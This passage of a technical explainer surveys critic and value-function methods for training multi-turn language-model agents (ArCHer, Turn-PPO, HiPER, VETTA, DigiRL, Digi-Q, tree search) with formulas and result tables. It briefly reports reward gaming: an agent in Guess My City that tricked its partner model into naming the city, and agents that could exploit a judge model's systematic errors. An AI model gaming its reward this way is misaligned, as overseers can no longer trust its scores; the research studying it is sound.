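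In the return-or-exchange task, the buffer might contain a turn in which the agent reported both possible savings. The turn earned no reward and V̄ for the next history is 0.8, so with γ = 0.95 the target for Q is 0.76. If the current policy reports the savings half the time and otherwise processes the exchange immediately, which has a Q of 0, V approaches 0.38. The advantage is then +0.38 for reporting the savings and −0.38 for the immediate exchange.

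Finally, the policy trains on these advantages, with three updates per round. It writes a fresh utterance for a stored history, and a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE changes the policy's weights to increase

Σ A(s, a) · log π(token i | s, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the utterance. Every token in the message that reports the savings gets the same +0.38, even the greeting at the start. If the message that processes the exchange opens with the same greeting, the greeting gets −0.38 there. Over many samples these two effects cancel, and the training signal that remains is on the tokens that distinguish the two messages.

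This cancellation takes many samples when utterances are long and varied. An optional model therefore predicts the advantage from the part of the utterance written so far, and training subtracts that prediction. Adding this model improved results by a large margin on Guess My City, a game in which the agent identifies a city by asking open questions.

The policy updates take little compute because they need no conversation partner, but they also let the policy drift towards utterances that the critic overrates. The next batch of episodes corrects this, because the agent sends those utterances and the buffer records what follows. As a further precaution, ArCHer uses the lower of two estimates, much as ILQL does, and trains only the critic for the first 10 to 20 rounds.

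### Why the token-level critic has a worse error bound

Zhou and colleagues prove bounds on the average squared error in a critic's advantages. In the worst case, the bound for a token-level critic is about γ√L times the bound for an utterance-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is about 7.6.

The square root comes from two opposing effects. Splitting each utterance into 64 token steps makes the chain of estimates 64 times longer, and the bound grows roughly in proportion. The split also turns each recorded utterance into 64 training examples, which reduces the statistical error by a factor of √64 = 8, leaving a net increase of 64/8 = 8. The γ comes from an inequality used in the proof.

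The theorem assumes that the critic's network can represent the result of applying the Bellman equation to any value function it can represent. Zhou and colleagues show that this condition is less demanding at the utterance level than at the token level. They also assume that the data cover everything the policy is likely to do, which is equally demanding at both levels.

The theorem does not show that a token-level critic is 7.6 times less accurate in practice, because it compares upper limits on the error, either of which could be far above the actual error. The errors are also in different quantities, the advantage of a whole utterance and the advantage of a single token. And the proof analyses a simplified procedure that evaluates a fixed policy on independent datasets, whereas ArCHer's policy changes as the critic trains.

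### What ArCHer achieved

The Twenty Questions task has 157 possible household objects. Each question lowers the score by one point, so scores range from −20 to 0. ArCHer reached a score of about −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. PPO discards its episodes after each update, and on this task it improved stably only with at least 1,024 new episodes per update.

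A score of −17 is poor, since plain imitation of recorded games scored −16.8 in the same paper's offline experiments. The hundredfold difference is therefore in how quickly the two methods reached a low level of play, although ArCHer later reached a much higher one.

In a version with ten possible objects, Zhou and colleagues describe the trained agent's strategy as close to an optimal binary search. In their sample game, the agent takes seven questions to get from "living thing" to "chair", and perfect halving would need at most five, so this description is generous. But the agent learned to use its first questions to narrow down the options, which helps only through a later guess.

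In Guess My City, the agent learned to trick the language model playing its partner into stating the city's name, and the researchers had to block answers that contained it. A critic can correctly assign a high value to such a trick, because it does lead to reward.

On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer outperformed GPT-3.5 with either of two prompts. It also did better than CHAI and imitation of the agent's best episodes. The online tests used only 100 shopping instructions, and ArCHer seems to have trained on the same ones, which would have given it an advantage over the prompted models. CHAI improved faster at first but reached a lower final level, probably because its critic could only choose among replies from a fixed model.

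These models are small by current standards. Zhou and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter policy on the ten-object game, and it learned faster than GPT-2. They acknowledge that ArCHer still needs thousands of interactions, and that learning from live conversations with people would require a method that needs only about 100.

### The same critic on fixed recordings

Without new episodes, nothing corrects an utterance that the critic overrates. The offline results for Twenty Questions show how much this matters:

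| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| IQL critic, policy trained with AWR | −14.1 |
| Critic of the recorded policy's values, policy trained with AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL critic, policy trained with REINFORCE and imitation | −15.3 |
| Imitating the best games | −15.4 |
| Imitating all games | −16.8 |
| IQL critic, policy trained with REINFORCE | −20 |

The first and last rows use the same critic loss. AWR trains only on recorded utterances, while REINFORCE also rewards new utterances that the critic happens to score highly. The REINFORCE policy got the lowest possible score, which means it never guessed the object. Adding imitation to REINFORCE prevented this failure but gave almost no gain over imitating the best games.

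The choice of critic mattered much less. Replacing IQL's approximate maximum with the average value under the recorded policy lowered performance by only 0.4 points. Zhou and colleagues call this a preliminary study and did not compare ArCHer with other leading offline methods. Digi-Q later adapted ArCHer's approach to device control.

### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

Turn-PPO, HiPER and VETTA, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), in which the critic estimates only V. They learn on-policy, from episodes that the current policy has just completed, rather than from a replay buffer as ArCHer does.

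PPO computes the TD error δ for each action, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from that point on:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. In the earlier three-turn conversation, γ was 0.9 and the TD errors were 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. With λ = 0, the advantage of the first turn is its own TD error, 0.04. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.13, and with λ = 1 it is the Monte Carlo error, 0.31. A higher λ makes the advantage depend less on the critic and more on how the rest of the episode went.

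PPO then limits how far each update can change the policy. It calculates the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the agent took it, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage gives no further incentive for change once its probability has risen by 20%. For a negative advantage, the incentive ends after a fall of 20%.

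Luck affects PPO's advantages more directly than ArCHer's. If a customer happens to send a friendly reply, V of the next state rises, and so does the advantage of the agent's last message. ArCHer's Q estimates the average result of sending such a message, whereas PPO needs many episodes to average out the luck.

### One value per turn

PPO for language models usually treats each token as an action. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes it harder for the critic to estimate values in multi-turn tasks. Within a response, the next state contains one more token, but at the end of the response it contains a new web page. They think that mixing such different steps makes the critic's estimates noisier.

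Turn-PPO computes one value at the end of each message or page from the environment, and one advantage for the agent's entire response. The probability ratio also covers the entire response, so it is the product of the token ratios. If each of 50 tokens becomes 0.5% more likely, the response becomes about 28% more likely and exceeds the usual clipping limit. Turn-PPO therefore clips updates much more often than token-level PPO. Li and colleagues think this is one reason its training is more stable.

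They compared the two versions on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make moves that are impossible to undo. The models come from Alibaba's open Qwen family, and the figures are average rewards:

| Task and model | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 (1.7 billion), no reasoning | 0.77 | 0.80 |
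| WebShop, Qwen3 (1.7 billion), with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The WebShop differences are small, and the averages have no error ranges, so Sokoban provides most of the evidence for turn-level values. Neither version was easy to tune. The critic needed a learning rate five to ten times higher than the policy's, and slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

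Li and colleagues also found that token-level PPO worked only with γ and λ both set to 1.0, because lower values shrink the final reward too much over thousands of tokens. Turn-PPO worked well with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9.

This finding raises the possibility that PPO's settings explain part of ArCHer's hundredfold advantage over it. Zhou and colleagues list 0.95 for both γ and λ in their token-level PPO. If both applied at every token, a TD error 50 tokens ahead would have counted for only about 0.6% of its size. Better settings might have made PPO considerably more efficient, though it would still have discarded old episodes.

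### Values for subgoals

Many tasks consist of stages that each last several turns, such as finding a cup, washing it and putting it in a cabinet. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its current subgoal at every turn. It first decides whether to keep the previous subgoal or switch, then writes the subgoal and then an action.

HiPER's critic has two output heads on one shared network. V_high(s) estimates the return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) estimates the return while the agent pursues subgoal o. During training, HiPER scores each action by the change in V_low. For the last action of a stage, it uses V_high at the point where the agent picks its next subgoal, so success in a later stage can raise the value of finishing the earlier one.

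Training treats each stage as a single step when evaluating the choice of a subgoal, so a twelve-turn episode with three subgoals has only three steps between the first choice and the final reward.

The decision to switch gets its own advantage:

A_switch = (q − β) · (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o))

Here o is the previous subgoal, q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability that it would switch. If V_high is 0.7, V_low is 0.5 and β is 0.3, switching has an advantage of 0.14 and staying has an advantage of −0.06. The difference between V_high and V_low is an explicit estimate of whether the agent would do better to drop its current subgoal.

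Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and PPO in 82.8%. On ALFWorld tasks that involve moving two objects, the rates were 95.5% and 75.0%. HiPER reached 80% success on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO took about 140. On WebShop, HiPER succeeded 83.3% of the time and PPO 68.7%.

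Peng and colleagues prove that, with exact values and λ = 1, their action advantages vary no more than those of ordinary GAE. The main experiments don't isolate this benefit because only HiPER is prompted to write subgoals, so some of its gain may come from writing down a plan.

### Combining turn and token advantages

With a turn-level advantage, every token in a response gets the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, keep this advantage but adjust it for each token. Their critic estimates one value before the response and another before each token in it. The system then runs GAE separately over turns and over tokens, and combines the results:

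A = A_turn + α(A_token − average A_token in the response)

Subtracting the average is called centring. It ensures that the turn-level advantage alone determines the average credit for the response. The number α sets the size of the token adjustments. With α = 1, a three-token response with a turn advantage of 0.3 might look like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
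| Token advantage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| After centring | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| With the turn advantage added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Adding the token advantages without centring would give 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, raising the average from 0.3 to 0.5. A larger α spreads the combined advantages further apart. With α = 3, which Chen and colleagues use for WebShop, they are 1.2, 0.0 and −0.3. Training then makes the third token less likely even though the response as a whole was better than average.

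VETTA computes the token advantages with γ = λ = 1, so each one is the final return minus the critic's estimate before that token. Centring the advantages therefore cancels the return. The advantages in the table would result from a return of 1 and estimates of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. If the episode had failed with the same estimates, the token advantages would have been −0.5, −0.9 and −1.0, but the centred values would still be 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2.

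In both successful and failed episodes, the token adjustments therefore depend only on the critic's estimates. They also don't show exactly where a response improved. If the estimates before the three tokens were 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, the second token would have raised the value, but the first would get equal credit. Chen and colleagues point out that the adjustment doesn't measure the effect of replacing a token.

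To find out which parts of the method matter, they trained several versions on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All versions with combined advantages used α = 3.

| Advantage that trains the policy | Values that the critic learns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token | Turn and token | 72.8% |
| Turn | Turn | 68.0% |
| Token | Turn and token | 67.4% |
| Turn | Turn and token | 59.8% |
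| Turn plus uncentred token | Turn and token | 55.0% |
| Token | Token | 44.8% |

Centring raised the success rate from 55.0% to 72.8%. The benefit of adding token adjustments is less certain, because a simple turn-level critic reached 68.0% and had a slightly higher average task score. It is also hard to explain why learning turn values too helped the token-based policy by 22.6 percentage points, while learning token values too hurt the turn-based policy by 8.2 points. Each trained model was evaluated once, so these figures don't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

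The best α also depends on the task. In a separate evaluation, raising it from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced success on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld gives clearer feedback after each action, while a WebShop search depends more on the choice of individual words.

### A two-block critic

A critic usually starts as a full copy of the pretrained language model, so it takes a lot of compute to run and train. Chen and colleagues kept only the first few transformer blocks. They compared critics with 2, 8 and all 28 blocks of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and left the policy at its full size.

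Policies trained with the two-block critic performed best on both ALFWorld and WebShop. Replacing the full critic with this smaller one also cut the median time for running and updating the critic from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds per training step on ALFWorld, and from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds on WebShop. The critic's share of each training step fell from more than a quarter to about 4%.

The experiment measured the policies' success, not the accuracy of the critics' values, so it doesn't establish that the smaller critic made better estimates. But it weakens the argument that learned critics require too much computing power. Sharing the small network between turn and token values also helped. On WebShop, a shared network with two output heads led to a success rate of 72.8%, compared with 58.4% for separate two-block critics.

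### Training without a critic

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces the critic with a comparison between several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the failed ones gets −0.58. A useful clarifying question in a failed conversation therefore gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that caused the failure. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal.

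GRPO trains no critic, so it has no value errors to pass from turn to turn. But it needs repeated attempts at each task, so a fixed number of episodes covers fewer tasks. It also produces no value estimates of intermediate states to examine.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, GRPO roughly matched token-level PPO in two WebShop settings, with average rewards of 0.72 and 0.78. Training collapsed in the third WebShop setting and in both Sokoban settings. For the WebShop collapse, the researchers tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for departing from the original model, and using more varied tasks in each batch. The last change delayed the collapse, but none of the changes prevented it. The researchers attribute the collapse to the uniform advantage across turns and the noise in comparisons between small groups of episodes.

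GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), a 2025 extension of GRPO, compares individual actions as well as whole episodes. When several attempts reach the same environment state, it compares the returns that followed each action taken there. This gives turn-level credit without a critic, but only where states recur. Attempts at a shopping task can easily reach the same product page, but exact conversations rarely repeat.

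Comparing these methods requires care because papers often reuse old results. The HiPER paper takes its WebShop figures for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO from the original GiGPO paper. According to Chen and colleagues, the PPO in that paper copies the final reward to the end of every response and runs GAE only within each response. Its critic therefore never passes value from one turn back to the previous one, so this PPO is a weak test of what critics can do over several turns.

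For Sokoban and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of science experiments), Chen and colleagues trained all the methods themselves, with 128 episodes per update. The two methods without a critic used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and the others used one attempt at each of 128. The sparse version of Sokoban mainly rewards completion, while the dense version also rewards progress along the way. These are the success rates:

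| Method | Learned critic | Sokoban, sparse | Sokoban, dense | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | No | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Token-level PPO | Yes | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | Yes | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | Yes | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

The token-level PPO in this comparison passes value between turns, but it did much worse than GiGPO on both versions of Sokoban and about as well on ScienceWorld, so a learned critic is not enough to beat critic-free methods. Turn-PPO did better than both critic-free methods in every column, so the unit the critic evaluates seems to matter more than whether there is a critic.

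VETTA's lead over Turn-PPO is less certain. On ScienceWorld the lead is about 27 of 1,819 tasks, and the Sokoban figures average three evaluations of a single trained model. VETTA's lead over GiGPO with the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop is also small (76.0% against 75.2%), and the GiGPO figure again comes from the original paper. HiPER's published 83.3% is higher than both, but Chen and colleagues did not run HiPER under their own conditions.

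It is unclear how common learned critics are in agent training in 2026. At the end of 2025, Li and colleagues described a direct adaptation of GRPO as the widely used method for multi-turn tasks, which suggests that training without a critic was the default. In their review of related research, Chen and colleagues discuss at least four methods from 2026 that learn value estimates (HiPER, SAO, HyGAE and POISE) and at least five that train no critic. Two of those five, GAGPO and Gated-BEPO, still compute values for intermediate states, but directly from groups of sampled episodes. This review covers research rather than practice, and neither group counted how many deployed agents were trained with a critic.

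## Value functions over web pages and device screens

A critic for customer-service chat can take the whole conversation as input. When an agent operates a phone or a website, its critic takes a screenshot or the text of a page, which shows only part of the environment's state. For example, the shopping basket may contain an item that the current page doesn't display.

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024) trains agents to operate Android phones and uses only the last two screenshots as the state. Two screenshots can show that the last tap did nothing, but not which shops the agent has already tried. The state is therefore only approximately Markov, whereas a state containing the full history is Markov by construction.

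### Screens that change by themselves

In WebShop's simulated shop, the same click always has the same result, but on a real phone it may not. Bai and colleagues list pop-up advertisements, login requests, reordered search results and partly loaded pages as causes. A good tap can therefore lead to a bad screen, so a critic has to average over this variation, much as a dialogue critic averages over customers' moods.

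Websites also change permanently. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on data from the first three days of June and then tracked its performance from 7 to 11 June. The frozen agent gradually got worse, while the performance of a copy that kept training on new episodes stayed steady. By the time of the Digi-Q experiments, newegg.com often blocked the agent, and the agent could no longer press Enter on costco.com. A critic trained on older recordings would still assign a high value to a filled-in search box on costco.com.

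New data would correct such values, but collecting it is slow and sometimes risky. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use graphical user interfaces (GUIs), puts the time for a single step at 0.5 to 2 seconds and mentions accidental deletions and unintended purchases as reasons to train on recordings instead.

### Rewards from a judge model

τ-bench and WebShop compute their rewards with a program. Writing one for every open-ended phone task would take a lot of work, so DigiRL uses a judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, looks at the screen and decides whether the agent has completed the instruction. The reward is 1 if it decides yes and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a critic trained on these rewards estimates

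V(s) ≈ P(the judge accepts the episode | s)

Random errors by the judge do little harm. If the agent completes the task 60% of the time from some state, and the judge also accepts 5% of the failures, the value is 0.62 instead of 0.60. Systematic errors do more harm. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that finds a MacBook on costco.com instead of ebay.com. If the judge always accepted this mistake, every step towards the wrong shop would get a high value and training would reinforce it. A more accurate critic would not help, because it would predict the judge's mistake more reliably.

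Bai and colleagues compared the judge with human evaluators and report an average error of 2.8%. For almost all the agents, the success rates measured by the judge and by the humans differed by less than 3%. The comparison included the trained agents, so they probably hadn't learned to exploit the judge on a large scale. But the success rates can be similar even when the judge makes many mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The same judge scored the test results of both DigiRL and Digi-Q, so any mistake it makes consistently would affect both the critic and the test results.

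*OpenWebRL* (2026) still uses a judge model to reward web agents. GPT-4.1 judges each episode from the instruction, the final response, recent screenshots and the action history. To save money, *OpenWebRL* also trains an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1's labels on 12,500 episodes. A critic trained with this smaller judge would predict an imitation of GPT-4.1's verdict. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) avoids judge models by training agents on cloned websites, where a program checks the site's database after each task.

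### State values in DigiRL

DigiRL starts from AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. The tasks come from Android in the Wild, a collection of instructions to carry out on a phone. The General set includes questions such as what is on a restaurant's menu. In the Web Shopping set, the agent has to find products on named sites.

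DigiRL learns two value estimates. The first takes only the instruction and predicts how often the agent succeeds at that task. The second also takes the current screen. Both use Monte Carlo regression with a cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[r log V + (1 − r) log(1 − V)]

where r is the judge's verdict on the finished episode. Like squared error, this loss is smallest when V equals the observed success rate. In the experiments it improved performance by about 12% over squared error.

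The instruction value selects episodes for training. DigiRL ranks them by r − V(instruction), so a success at a task that usually fails comes first. This directs training towards tasks that the agent is only beginning to solve. The screen value then selects individual actions. For any action before the last, the advantage is

A = λⁿr + (1 − λⁿr)(V(s′) − V(s))

where n is the number of steps left and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the episode succeeds two steps later, and the action raises V from 0.4 to 0.6. The advantage is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40. DigiRL imitates actions with an advantage above 1/H, where H is the maximum episode length, and ignores the rest. This is a simplified form of AWR in which every action has a weight of one or zero.

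The critic estimates only state values (V), so random events affect its advantages as directly as they do in PPO. For example, a pop-up can give a correct tap a negative advantage. The critic also can't compare the tap with alternatives the agent never tried.

After training on recordings and then on new episodes, DigiRL succeeded on 71.9% of General test tasks and 67.2% of Web Shopping tasks. An agent trained to imitate successful episodes, using a similar amount of data, succeeded on 61.5% and 57.8%. With recordings alone, DigiRL scored 62.8% on General and imitation scored 50.7%, but both scored 45.8% on Web Shopping.

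### How Digi-Q trains its critic

*Digi-Q*, by largely the same group, learns an action value from recordings, so its critic can also score taps the agent never made. AutoUI produced the recordings by attempting the tasks, including 1,296 episodes for Web Shopping. Training then has three stages.

The first stage fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, to produce features for the critic. Before fine-tuning, the model could answer questions about a screen but was often wrong about whether a click would open a new page, so it is trained to predict whether an action changes the screen. Each recorded step is labeled "yes" if the pixel difference between the screenshots before and after the action exceeds a threshold, and "no" otherwise. The VLM receives the earlier screenshot, with a cursor drawn at the place of the click, and learns to predict the label.

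This label measures change in the screen rather than progress on the task, so an accidental tap on an advertisement also counts. This stage is only meant to make the features depend on the action, and later training on rewards has to separate useful changes from useless ones.

The second stage freezes the VLM and feeds its internal representation of the yes/no answer into a small network that outputs Q. This network is trained by TD learning with ArCHer's two losses. It has only about 1% as many parameters as the VLM, which saves computation and avoids the instability that TD learning can cause in large models. V doesn't depend on the action, so it uses image features without the special fine-tuning.

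The published Digi-Q algorithm finishes training the critic before it updates the policy. The actions sampled for the V loss therefore come from the initial policy, AutoUI, so V should estimate how well AutoUI would do from a given screen. These estimates will tend to be too low for the better agent that Digi-Q produces.

The third stage trains the policy. For each recorded screen, the initial policy proposes 16 actions, the critic scores them, and the new policy learns to imitate the highest-scoring one if its advantage is positive. If V is 0.30 and the best of the 16 has a Q of 0.45, the policy imitates it. If V is 0.50, the policy learns nothing from that screen. (The main formula sets the threshold at zero, but the appendix gives 1/H, which is 0.05 for Web Shopping.)

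Picking the highest of 16 estimates favours actions that the critic overrates, as in plain Q-learning. Digi-Q, however, uses the maximum only to choose which action the policy imitates. Its TD targets use the average over the policy's actions, so one overrated tap has much less effect on the values of earlier screens.

### Results on Android

These are success rates on the first 96 instructions of each test set:

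| Method | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Imitating successful recordings | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, recordings only | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, recordings only | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL with new episodes | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q beat offline DigiRL by 12.2 points on General and 10.4 on Web Shopping. The standard deviations over three repetitions are at most 4.7 points, so the lead is probably real. Digi-Q was still ahead of offline DigiRL with only 256 recorded episodes, and it roughly matched the version of DigiRL that could collect new episodes. The DigiRL figures differ from those in the DigiRL paper because the Digi-Q paper used new recordings and some shopping sites had started to block agents.

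Digi-Q gives an example of what an action value can add. One recorded episode completed a task with many redundant steps, and another took a short route but failed. The Digi-Q agent combined them into a short successful route, which imitating either episode would not have produced. The researchers chose this single example, but it illustrates the trajectory stitching that Abdulhai and colleagues describe.

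### What the ablations show

The researchers changed one part of the critic at a time and measured success on Web Shopping:

| Critic | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf VLM features | 31.9% |
| Monte Carlo regression instead of TD learning | 37.5% |
| Features from BLIP-2 (images) and BERT (text) | 47.6% |
| Full Digi-Q | 58.0% |

DigiRL-style critics can use features from two older models, BLIP-2 and BERT, instead of a generative VLM. These features worked better than the VLM's did before fine-tuning, so the larger model didn't help until it had learned to represent the effects of actions.

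Monte Carlo regression cost 20.5 points, which the researchers attribute to the high variance of its value estimates.

A third experiment kept the full critic and varied only the rule that turns its values into behaviour. The last column shows how far the trained policy's token probabilities moved from the recorded policy, as measured by KL divergence:

| Extraction rule | Success rate | Distance from recorded policy |
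|---|---|---|
| None (recorded policy) | 25.0% | 0 |
| AWR | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% | 7.15 |
| Imitating the best of 16 | 58.0% | 3.28 |

With the same critic, the success rate therefore ranged from below that of the recorded policy to more than double it. A low success rate doesn't prove that a critic is poor, since the extraction rule may have made poor use of its estimates.

The researchers attribute AWR's failure to its staying too close to the recorded data. But the best-of-16 policy moved only slightly further away, so the direction of the change must matter more than its size. AWR and REINFORCE could only reweight the recorded action, while the best-of-16 rule could choose among new ones. Success rose steadily as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16. Very small advantages may also have contributed to AWR's failure. Without rescaling, an advantage of 0.05 gives a weight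 of e^0.05 ≈ 1.05, which makes training almost the same as plain imitation. The 19.4% result doesn't show that AWR performs poorly in general, since DigiRL's simplified version of it reached 47.6%.

The REINFORCE agent had a different problem. In one example, it reached costco.com, clicked the warehouse button and then clicked it ten more times. The researchers blame REINFORCE's negative updates, which lower the probability of actions with negative advantages and can make training on fixed data unstable.

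### How Q can collapse into V

An action-value critic can have a low error and still be useless for choosing between actions. Suppose the data contain two screens, with one good tap and one bad tap recorded equally often on each:

| Screen | Q of good tap | Q of bad tap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Product page | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A critic that ignores the tap and outputs the average value for the screen is off by only 0.05 and accounts for about 97% of the variance in these values. But its Q equals V, so every advantage is zero and the 16 candidates are tied.

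Training can easily produce a critic that ignores the action. Distinguishing good screens from bad ones accounts for most of the reduction in squared error, and hardly any screen in the recordings appears with several different actions. If the features contain little information about the action, the best the network can do is predict the average value over actions, which is V for the policy that recorded the data.

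The Digi-Q paper is inconsistent about which features caused the collapse. It blames the off-the-shelf VLM features when discussing the ablations, but the BLIP-2 and BERT features when discussing example screens. There it says the off-the-shelf VLM reduced the problem, although that critic still failed to separate clicks at different positions. The success rates fit the first account better, because a critic that ignored actions should not have reached 47.6%. The paper supports neither account with a measurement of how much Q varied between actions on the same screen, so it shows that fine-tuned features helped but does not establish that they prevented a collapse.

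### Comparison with human judgement

The researchers also compared advantages with human judgments of whether an action made progress towards the goal. In the several example steps they show, the full critic gives good actions positive advantages and bad ones negative advantages, while Monte Carlo regression often gets the sign wrong. This comparison is qualitative and covers a handful of chosen screens, so it doesn't establish how often the critic is right.

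In a larger check, reported in an appendix, the researchers labelled 483 states by hand as having a good or bad action. They plotted each critic's agreement with these labels against the amount of computation, but give no table. Digi-Q's agreement rose quickly. TD learning on all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter VLM did worse, and its agreement eventually fell with further training. Before scoring, the researchers shifted each critic's advantages to average zero, so the check cannot detect a constant error in the advantages, which would affect which actions pass Digi-Q's threshold.

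### Other trained critics for GUI agents

Digi-Q still needs recorded attempts with rewards. *VEM* (2025) trains a "value environment model" offline on human demonstrations, then uses its scores to train a policy without a real device. The model estimates an action's value from the meaning of the interface elements rather than predicting the next screen, which would introduce further errors. On Android in the Wild, it did better than earlier methods that need no environment. The value model requires labelling, and reducing it is a goal for future work.

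WebRL, an actor-critic method from 2024, learns from new attempts on websites. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) notes that WebRL trains a separate reward model to label these attempts, so its critic also learns to predict a judge's verdict. *AutoGLM* (2024) reports that when the agent fails a task, WebRL generates harder and easier variants of the instruction and also uses the critic to filter them before the next round of training. DigiRL's instruction value has a similar purpose, but it selects finished episodes rather than new tasks.

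*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes early experiments with PPO on GUI tasks in which the critic's values often correlated negatively with the rewards. The developers then trained the value model separately before reinforcement learning, which led to consistently higher rewards. They chose PPO over GRPO for their main experiments because PPO produced higher and more stable rewards.

### Searching with a value estimate

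A value estimate can also guide an agent during a task, without changing the policy. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, use one to guide a search through web pages. Their critic is OpenAI's GPT-4o, without further training. They show it the instruction and the screenshots so far, and ask whether the task is complete and, if not, whether the agent is on the right track. Each answer scores 1 for "complete", 0.5 for "on track" or 0 for "failure", and the value is the average over 20 sampled answers. If 6 answers are "complete", 10 are "on track" and 4 are "failure", the value is (6 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/20 = 0.55.

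If the agent is certain to finish from a page but hasn't finished yet, that page should score only 0.5, so the score isn't a probability of success.

The search keeps a list of pages to explore and always continues from the most promising one. It scores that page, has the language model propose up to five next actions, and adds the resulting pages to the list. It stops when a score is high enough or after 20 pages, and then goes to the best page it has found. On *VisualWebArena* (2024), a set of tasks on copies of real websites, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena, which has text-based tasks, the rate went from 15.0% to 19.2%. These rates are history now, but the comparison of value estimates on 200 tasks is still informative:

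| Value estimate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 answers | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 answers | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 answers | 37.0% |
| True reward | 43.5% |

The true reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else, so it gives no guidance on pages where the task is unfinished. Using it still worked better than using GPT-4o's graded scores. In this system, reliably recognising a finished task helped more than GPT-4o's estimates of progress. The gains from search are therefore weak evidence that the scores capture how useful an intermediate page is for completing the task.

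Search also requires returning to earlier pages. The system does this by resetting the site and repeating the actions that led to the page, which is slow, and impossible after an irreversible action such as placing an order. Koh and colleagues suggest building a check for destructive actions into the value function.

*ExACT* (2024) compares a single prompted value estimate with one from a debate between several models. *Agent Q* (2024) uses tree search and the model's criticism of its own actions to produce training data, from which the policy learns to prefer better actions. When it also used search at run time, it exceeded average human performance on WebShop. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) uses tree search to train a separate critic that guides the choice of actions.

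### Reranking proposed actions

Reranking doesn't require the agent to undo actions, because the critic chooses before the agent acts. In *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026), a fixed VLM proposes three actions at each step, and the agent executes the one with the highest Q-value. The critic is a network of about 11 million parameters that takes frozen VLM features as input. It trains on recorded episodes using implicit Q-learning with an expectile of 0.7 or 0.8. A higher expectile made the values overconfident on datasets with many failures.

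They tested it on 590 tasks on live websites:

| Policy | Single proposal | Random choice of three | Critic's choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

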